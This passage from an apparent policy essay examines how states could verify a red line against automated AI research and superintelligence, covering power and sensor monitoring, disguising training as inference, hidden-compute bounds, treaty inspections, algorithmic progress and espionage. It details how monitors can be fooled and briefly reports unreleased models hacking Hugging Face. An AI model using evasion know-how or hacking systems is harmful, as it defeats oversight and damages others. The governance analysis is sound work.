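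Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier that had learned only from the other three. These classifiers caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%.

A verifier could also use the sensors already built into chips, which would require no new equipment. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these sensors to identify training with about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, though accuracy fell to 43% when training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a verifier that distrusts the operator has little reason to trust the readings.

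All these classifiers learn what training looks like, so they may miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything unfamiliar. On one H200 running a small model, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

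One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run should produce.

The method also depends on a good recording of the declared work. With one flawed recording, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on innocent work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Running known training to see whether the monitor responds would have exposed this fault, but Kimpson found that some corrupted recordings would pass even that test.

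### How much work a power meter could miss

It is one thing to recognise training and another to measure how much computation has taken place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much undeclared work a chip could do without its energy use looking wrong. They express the answer as a number, β:

β = largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out ÷ amount of declared-format computation the machine could do in the same time.

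"Declared-format" refers to the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. If β were 0.1 for a site with 100,000 chips, the operator could be hiding the work of 10,000 of them.

The problem is like working out how far a car has gone from the fuel it used, without knowing its exact fuel consumption. The total energy is

declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead.

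The verifier knows the total and, if it can trust the declaration, the number of declared operations. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the overhead varies too. To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could explain. If the declared work in fact used less energy than that, the difference could have powered hidden work. Therefore

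hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in declared energy + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so β is whichever of these two limits is smaller.

On an Nvidia A100, the energy per declared operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the cheapest hidden operation took 0.51. The worst case comes when declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity. The energy limit is then

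0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16,

where 0.26 is the contribution of the overhead. In other words, the meter could not exclude hidden work amounting to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips process some number formats faster than others.

This is an upper bound because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of a machine's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. They then calculated how far β would fall if the verifier knew or could safely assume more. The last column of the table applies their single-chip results to a large site, which they did not do themselves.

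| What the verifier has or assumes, adding one item per row | β | Work it could miss at a site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted meter and a check on the declared number format | 1.16 | More than the whole site's declared capacity |
| Knows the chips' clock speed and re-runs the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 | 34,000 chips |
| Assumes that hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as two language-model computations the researchers measured | 0.071 | 7,100 chips |
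| Assumes that the chips were in use throughout | 0.059 | 5,900 chips |

Only the first of the three improvements gives the verifier more access to the site. The other two are assumptions about what the operator is doing. The first is not yet possible because no reliable way of observing a rival's clock speed is ready for use. Without one, re-running the work would leave β at about 1.

Missing 5.9% of the computation at a large site would still matter because, on the earlier assumptions, 5,900 H100s could run about 2,400 copies of a large model. So power readings may be quite good for detecting a big training run, but they are poor evidence that the site is running nothing else.

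### Why automated research is harder to recognise

None of these experiments included automated AI research, so the rest of this paragraph is based on how such research would probably work. Most of the computing would be inference by agents, and the rest would be experiments, many of them small training runs. A company that sells a coding assistant runs much the same kind of inference for its customers, so a monitor that compares power use with declared inference might find nothing unusual.

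The small experiments might not reveal it either. In the facility-level simulations, an innocent data centre also ran four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (which adapt an existing model), which together used a tenth of the AI workload's peak power. Kimpson and colleagues set their threshold so that these would rarely trigger an alarm. A detector tuned this way might therefore miss the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja single out for a red line.

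*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as their methods converge, and finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they could largely set the second problem aside, because they didn't think existing models could substantially advance AI research. That judgement is now more than a year old, and developers have been trying hard to build models that can. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring inference could eventually become impossible if governments wait too long.

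To identify automated research, a verifier would need to know which models are running, what instructions they receive and what happens to the results. That information is in the chips' data, the developer's records and the memories of its remaining human staff.

### What access each method needs

The methods differ a good deal in what the operator would have to allow.

| Method | Access needed | Tested on |
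|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the whole site | A meter on the supply cable that the operator can't secretly alter | Simulated data centres |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Equipment inside the servers, probably with continuous monitoring on site | One H200 |
| Comparison with declared work | The same probe, a list of declared work and temporary access to the operator's chips | One H200 |
| Chips' built-in sensors | Readings from the operator's own software | Nine types of chip |
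| Estimate of hidden computation | A trusted meter, a trusted declaration and chips on which to repeat the work | A few A100s |

A declaring state would have little of this access to a distant rival's data centre. A spy might attach a device to the supply cable, or a hacker might copy readings from the building's own meters. But the rival controls the meters and could find the device. The published detection rates assume that the verifier owns the meter and that nobody has tampered with it.

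In practice, this kind of evidence mostly requires an agreement. That brings back the circularity MIRI found in the plan for mutual sabotage. The plan relies on a threat to obtain inspections, but the threat depends on those same inspections.

### Six ways to verify an agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out four things that two states would each have to check about the other if they agreed on limits. The rival's declared computing must have taken place as described and must comply with the rules. Its known data centres must have no large undeclared uses, and the rival must have no large hidden data centres. A rational cheat will get around whichever check is weakest, so the whole system is only about as good as that check.

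Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the models, code and data they have used | Some features exist, but experts have often broken similar ones. Secure versions may require new chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Unproven. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
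| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total computation, and trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Unproven. Precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which means millions of them |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Available soon and fairly cheap, but of uncertain reliability |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Available soon and fairly cheap, but of uncertain reliability |
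| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, and possible without the rival's consent |

Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get round the three technical layers until much more research, testing and construction has been done. The security features in chips are the most promising for detecting automated research, because they could show directly what the chips had run. They could also be the most expensive. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has more than ten times as much computing power as those chips provide. Operators could add some versions of the network taps and sensors to the chips they already have, without replacing them. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper than one per chip, but would give less precise estimates.

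Classifiers like Gargiulo and Kulp's have only a supporting role in this scheme. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse to verify a rule that allows some kinds of training or inference and forbids others, as a red line at automated research would.

### What continuous monitoring would involve

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is one possible strict version. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth the size of the run in the earlier example. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

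Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Training on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a cluster too small to declare could do little forbidden training.

Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They could have declared work re-run to see whether it gave the same results. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since large training runs need far more communication than inference. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

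This level of intrusion has precedents. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Remote monitoring might eventually replace some of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could resist secret cheating by a capable state. Putting these features into new chips could take about four more years, although Scher and colleagues hope that owners could modify existing chips in one or two years.

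Even this draft relies on monitoring researchers, rather than on sensors, to check compliance with its ban on the most dangerous AI research. A red line that covered only automated research would mean fewer restrictions to enforce, but it would lose the simple size limits that make the rest of the draft comparatively easy to check.

### How a rival could show that it has not crossed

Inspections can also strengthen the assurance behind a red line, because they give a wrongly suspected rival a way to clear itself. Suppose one signal has left the declaring state 30% confident that a site is secretly training a model. The rival lets it install a power meter, which raises no alarm for a day. If the simulated detection rates are right, confidence falls to about 5%, even if the rival could be using the best hiding method that Kimpson and colleagues tested. In the earlier illustration, a quiet cyber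 operation was worthwhile only above 10%, so it would no longer be worthwhile. If the state instead suspected automated research, a day without an alarm would change its confidence very little.

A rival with honest intentions may still have valuable secrets, including its models' parameters and training methods. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states could analyse sensitive data on a jointly secured computer cluster. The verifier would supply and protect the machines, while the rival would control what information left the cluster, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, intended to let one party test another's data without seeing it. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but current versions probably could not withstand attacks by a hostile state.

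Sensors can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and parameters, or even users' text. Their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings per second, so a verifier might be able to use slower sensors that reveal less.

The rival would also worry that declaring a data centre shows its opponent where to strike. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a threat to disable a site is more believable when everyone knows where it is. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

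An agreement would also give both sides ways to respond to ambiguous evidence without attacking. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown. A rival that could explain an alarm would have a reason to cooperate at each stage, so a refusal would add to the evidence against it.

The declaring state would have to accept the same scrutiny. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors could each veto the other country's training runs above the lower limit.

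## Algorithmic progress and the time left to respond

Satellites, chip counts and power meters measure computation or the equipment that performs it. They can help a state monitor a red line only while trying to build superintelligence takes a lot of computation, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. These gains in algorithmic efficiency come from better model designs, better selection of training text and better ways to reward models for solving problems.

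An algorithmic improvement is mostly a change to computer code. Researchers test it in small experiments on chips the company already owns, alongside many other ideas that fail, and then use it in the next training run. The company doesn't have to clear land, order a substation or import anything. Its data centre draws the same power as before the discovery, and it can send the method to another site in a small file.

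But the improvement weakens every physical signature. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who needed 25,000 H100s for ten weeks, finds methods three times as efficient. About 8,300 chips could then train the same model in the same time, using 11 megawatts instead of 33, which is close to the level at which analysts can no longer recognise data centres in satellite images. Or the original chips could finish in 23 days, leaving a third of the time to detect the run with a power meter or to sabotage it. Either way, the run would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁵, so it might fall below a limit that it would once have exceeded.

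### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation models from different years needed to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to published results on how well language models predict text, and found a 22,000-fold gain over about a decade, or 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, also from research published in 2024. Over the same period, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

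Gundlach and colleagues (2025) broke the gain into parts in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and got a smaller total of 3,360-fold, or about 2.25-fold a year. Rebalancing model size against the amount of training text accounted for a factor of 3.7, and smaller innovations together accounted for 2.6. That leaves a factor of about 350 for a single change, the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to transformers, which process many tokens at once.

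The benefit of that switch depends on how much computation a developer has. It was enormous at the scale of the largest models of 2023, but for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the decade's improvements together might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues allow for better hardware. A small hidden project may therefore gain less from new methods than a frontier company does. The result also means that yearly averages smooth over large jumps, so a declaring state that extrapolates from them could be badly wrong about any particular year.

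A more direct method is to find a new model that matches an older frontier model and compare the computation each used. Using this method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports reductions from twofold to 400-fold. The median was about tenfold a year, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because there were so few examples.

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The first two cover only the initial training on text, whereas comparisons of finished models also include improvements in later training. Some small models also learn from the answers of larger ones, so their own training computation leaves out much of the computation that went into producing them. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on how quickly models have become able to do longer tasks, argues that companies can find entirely new approaches, such as large-scale reinforcement learning,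 that add a lot of capability for a fraction of the usual training computation.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, uses effective compute in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) to put both sources of progress, more computation and better methods, on one scale. Growth in effective compute is how much more computation a developer would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's methods. If a company uses five times as much computation and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute has grown 15-fold.

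The most recent evidence, though indirect, points to faster gains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If the company's computation grew at its usual rate, all the extra progress must come from better methods, which must then be improving two to three times as fast as they used to. If the earlier rate was threefold a year, the new rate would be 9-fold to 27-fold a year. These figures depend on a chain of assumptions about one company, but they make tenfold a year look less extreme than it did in 2025.

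### How quickly a visible project shrinks

If the computation for a fixed capability falls by a constant factor each year, the time before a project can shrink from one size to another is

years = log(chips needed now ÷ chips needed later) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

The table applies this to a project that needs 100,000 chips today, which a state would find hard to hide. It shows when 10,000 of the same chips could complete the project in the same time. A site with 10,000 chips is near the limit of what satellites can recognise. The last column also accounts for the trend towards chips that do about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year.

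| Yearly gain | Origin of the figure | 10,000 chips are enough after | Power falls to a tenth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years | 2 years |
| 2.25-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 2.7-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 3-fold | A round figure | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 6-fold | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years | 1 year |
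| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year | 10 months |

If algorithmic progress cuts the number of chips a project needs to a third each year, a project that needs a million chips would fit on 10,000 after 4.2 years. A project that needs 100,000 chips would get there in half that time.

The calculation holds the capability fixed, but frontier capabilities keep advancing. The first attempt to build superintelligence will probably use as much computation as its developers can get, so better methods may not reduce the computation it uses. Better methods matter more for later attempts, because once one developer has shown that a capability is possible, the number of states and companies that could reproduce it in secret grows every year.

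Algorithmic progress also weakens limits on training runs. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP and require permission for those above 10²². If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model at the upper limit today could be trained without permission in 4.2 years. If it falls tenfold each year, that would take two years. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to lower both limits every year, until they were regulating computers that ordinary laboratories own. The alternative is to slow the improvement of methods, which is why the draft also bans some AI research, but a ban on research is much harder to check than a ban on buildings.

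### DeepSeek-R1 as a test of outside observation

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek had spent far less than American companies spent on frontier models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms.

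Much of what surprised people was already public:

- In February 2024 DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1.
- In May it released V2, with a paper describing a design that needed much less memory.
- In November it put a preview of R1 online, where anyone could try it.
- In late December it released V3, the model on which it built R1, and reported that the final training run had taken 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips just under two months, at a cost of about $5.6 million.

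V3 was roughly on trend. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which V3 beat on many tests, are around 2 × 10²⁵. Training compute therefore fell sixfold in the 21 months between the two releases, or 2.7-fold a year, which matches the average Ho and colleagues found. An analyst who relied on their paper could have predicted a model like V3 at about that time, though not which company would build it.

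Senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations still said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers, according to a report in *The Cipher Brief* that AI Frontiers quotes. The report infers that intelligence agencies had not given adequate warning. That may be right, but officials can be surprised by something an analyst had already described in a memo, and neither article gives direct evidence of what the agencies knew.

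Observers seem to have been surprised because they failed to read and believe public documents, not because they lacked secret intelligence. This is discouraging for a declaring state because it was an easy case. DeepSeek wanted people to know what it had done, whereas a rival making a bid for superintelligence would publish none of it. At the usual 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the V3 run needed less than three megawatts, so satellites would have been unlikely to single out the building. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at just $294,000.

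However, R1 does not show that a small project can take the lead. It followed o1, and the $5.6 million left out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek pointed out. That research also required a larger stock of chips. A state that watched only large data centres would have missed R1, but it would have seen the American projects that DeepSeek was catching up with.

Writing in AI Frontiers, Arnold recommends that states track new algorithms, architectures and data-efficient methods as closely as they track computing power, chips and data centres. This is feasible while companies publish. Leading Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so American analysts can test them directly. Arnold expects Chinese laboratories to be harder to infiltrate than American ones, so the United States would lose a good deal of information if China told its companies to stop publishing.

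### How much outsiders know about the leading laboratories

As of late 2026, the best information about research inside a frontier company comes from METR. Between August and October, it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staffing and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR*, 2026).

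METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main evidence was an index combining many tests, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

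METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is sensible, and it is a stronger reason to withhold the information from a foreign government. Even with the redacted evidence, readers could not have settled every question, because METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

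Anthropic's own statements had been less informative. In May, METR (2026) found that a company report from February did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace, but called a doubling plausible in a private version of the same report. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97.

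The assessment also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. In the earlier illustration, a state needed 16 weeks in total to detect a bid, assess it, decide and act. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

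#### What public evidence would have suggested

Outsiders could see some of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that three of four public measures had sped up relative to a steady trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, but could not determine a growth rate. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He found that, under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

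An outsider who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models are consistent with a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old pace, but this reading fails once the internal models are included. He was also surprised by how many experts were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a slowdown in 2026–27.

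The gap between internal and public models seems to be large. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026), who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, reported for Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold. Some employees want future models to stay inside the companies permanently. If that happened, foreign analysts could not test them, and the most capable systems would leave traces only when their owners announced a result or something went wrong. Mills reports that an unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic presented in November, and that unreleased models were responsible for the hacking of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

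On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced another such result. Over the preceding months, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to publish and when. They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. A rival's intelligence service would want an ability to break codes to be among the first things it learned about, yet China apparently learned of this one from a press release, unless its spies had already found out. The US government was much better informed, but only because the companies chose to tell it.

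#### Whether AI can already do the research

How close the companies are to fully automating research is harder to establish. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened, but that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of work. By that account, most of the transition to automated research had already happened without any change an outsider could have seen.

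AI agents have done less well in published experiments. In July 2026 researchers reported that agents could do the engineering work of AI research but struggled with other critical parts of it. The agents' logs showed five kinds of failure, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in the same ways.

These findings are compatible with METR's. A model can save researchers a lot of time on engineering without being able to do a whole research project, and according to Mills, the companies' internal models are far more powerful than their public ones. This is a problem for a red line at automated research, because a state that relied on public tests would conclude that the line was still some way off, while a state with METR's access would be much less sure.

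### From faster research to superintelligence

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's work, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra starts from the estimate that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power is growing at its previous rate, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12-fold.

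Cotra then points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. To illustrate why with a simple invented model, suppose that research now runs at twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles each time the developer completes what used to be a year's progress. The first year's progress takes six months, the next takes three, and the one after that takes six weeks.

| Old-pace years of progress completed | Current pace | Time since the start | Time left at most |
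|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 0 | 12 months |
| 1 | 4 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 8 times | 9 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 16 times | 10.5 months | 6 weeks |

The total is always less than a year, however far away superintelligence is. A developer that would have needed five years at the old pace gets there in about 11 months and 20 days, and one that would have needed fifty years takes only about 11 days longer. In practice, something would eventually slow the process, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

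The answer depends heavily on how strongly the gains compound. If each year's worth of progress raised the pace by a quarter instead of doubling it, eight years' worth would take at most two and a half years. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, it would take four years. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

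### Is there time to respond?

Published estimates of the time available differ by a factor of several hundred or more, partly because they have different starting points. The table compares them with the 16 weeks in the earlier illustration.

| Estimate | What it covers | Length | Compared with 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", cited by AI Frontiers | The rise to superintelligence | Minutes to days | Over before the state notices |
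| David Abecassis | Automated research to superintelligence | Days to weeks | Probably over before the state has assessed the evidence |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Automated research to superintelligence | Months to years | Three months is too short. A year leaves 36 weeks |
| Delaney | The rise to superintelligence | Months to years | The same |
| Cotra's naive extrapolation | November 2026 to superintelligence | Under a year | Up to 36 weeks, if the state started in November |

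Some economic models, as METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes, also have automated research compressing many years of progress into months.

Sixteen weeks may be optimistic. Israel obtained photographs from inside Syria's secret reactor in March 2007 and bombed it in September. So a government that was determined to act and faced no nuclear retaliation took six months to go from near-proof to an attack on one known building. A cyber operation could be quicker if the state had already broken into the right network, but it would still have to work out whether the rival had crossed the line.

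Arnold worries in AI Frontiers that espionage and future inspection tools could not keep up with a sudden breakthrough. A laboratory might make one and deploy the result, or lose control of it, before rivals clearly understood what was happening. If the step from automated research to superintelligence takes only days or weeks, as Abecassis suggests, a red line at automated research would give no useful warning either.

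Hendrycks and Khoja correctly reply that few forecasts are that short. But their own range, "months to years", is wide enough that a state declaring a red line could either succeed or fail, and the case for the upper end has weakened since they wrote in September 2025. Their fallback, an earlier line with a wider safety margin, would have to depend largely on the size of data centres or training runs, and better methods steadily reduce the size needed to reach a given capability.

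Delaney thinks China would notice an American intelligence explosion in its early stages, as automated research scaled up. A large algorithmic breakthrough could take China by surprise, he says, but such a breakthrough would be unexpected because progress has been fairly steady. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be working on other designs that need fewer chips while the United States pulls ahead.

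The events of 2026 partly support him. Anthropic's acceleration built up over about a year, slowly enough for a competent intelligence service with good access to follow. But it surprised people who study the subject full time, and METR needed a year of internal data to estimate the pace to within a factor of about two.

In the doubling model, research accelerates from twice its old pace to eight times in nine months. A state that needs 16 weeks to respond would have ten weeks to spare if it began at four times the old pace, but would be three weeks too late if it waited until eight times. To tell those two paces apart, it would need recent figures from inside the rival's laboratory, which satellite images and power readings could not provide.

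## Spies, insiders and deception

To estimate how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating, METR needed internal test results, records of how the company used its chips, and conversations with staff. It also had the company's permission. A declaring state that wanted the same information about a rival would have to piece it together from published work, insiders and spies.

### What only inside information shows

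If the state knew a rival's methods, it could work out how much the rival can get out of each chip, and so how large a hidden project would have to be. Internal test results would show how good the rival's unreleased models are, and its plans would show what it means to train next and when. Evidence of intent matters most, because a bid for superintelligence differs from ordinary competition in its purpose. It is also the hardest to get, since the people in charge may disagree or be undecided.

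| Source | What it can reveal | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Published research, released models and job advertisements | Methods, the abilities of released models, and the skills a developer is looking for | Anyone can check it, but the rival chooses what to publish and when |
| Defectors and whistleblowers | Plans, intent and the existence of secret projects | They have first-hand knowledge, but they come forward when they choose, and some lie |
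| Recruited staff | Much the same, with answers to follow-up questions | Often good for years, but each person sees only part of the project and may be working for the other side |
| Network intrusion | Documents, code, test results and messages in bulk | The copies are exact, but the originals may be wrong, outdated or planted |

A lack of publications can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing articles on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that this probably meant a secret weapons project. But human sources can be badly wrong. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories, which the United States cited in its case for the 2003 invasion. He later admitted making them up.

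A state's chance of having a source inside a project rises with the number of people who work on it. Fewer than one in a thousand employees of the Manhattan Project spied for the Soviet Union. If each member of a secret AI project had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a source, a project with 1,000 people would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a project with 100 people would have a 10% chance.

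Automated research would therefore make human sources scarcer just as the rival approached the red line. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. Network intrusion might recover some of the lost intelligence, because AI agents leave written records of their instructions, code and results.

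### How well developers protect their secrets

The usual scale for AI security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. A model's weights are its parameters.

| Security level | What a system at this level can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur hackers |
| SL2 | Professional attackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
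| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Most operations to which those agencies give top priority |

In mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies at roughly SL3, a level that is not meant to stop a state. This rating is one analyst's judgement, and companies publish too little for outsiders to check it. Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day the company launched a limited release.

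Parameters are easier to protect than ideas. A large model's parameters can fill terabytes, so a company can keep them on guarded servers and limit how quickly data leaves the building. But an algorithmic insight may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways such insights could get out. The experts consulted for the paper thought human intelligence methods highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability.

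A state that declares a red line may need only small pieces of information, such as the date of a planned training run or an estimate of how much research is being done by AI agents. A company could guard its models' parameters well and still leak most of this information.

Keeping ideas from a capable state would change how researchers work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection to require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. Each researcher would know only part of the work. A company would also lose some of its best people to vetting. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China by some measures. Suspicion based on origin has backfired before. The United States deported the Chinese-born engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven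 allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

### Open American companies and closed Chinese ones

In 2025 Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that China could probably spy on American AI development more easily than the United States could spy on China's. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, and even the largest had lax security. Leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government, which can demand their help at any time, and the Chinese state faces few limits on surveillance at home.

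Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Outsiders can test an open model to see what it can do, and read the accompanying paper to learn roughly how its developers made it. But they cannot tell from either whether the company has a stronger model in reserve or what the government has asked it to build.

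If Arnold is right, the United States may know China's methods fairly well but its intentions poorly, while China may know a good deal about both American methods and American intentions. China would then have better evidence to support a red line than the United States would. That could change if American companies tightened their security, as many people in Washington and Silicon Valley want.

### Better security makes a red line less credible

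The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) recounts. Even without an agreement, a state can also face this problem if its weak security lets rivals see what it is doing.

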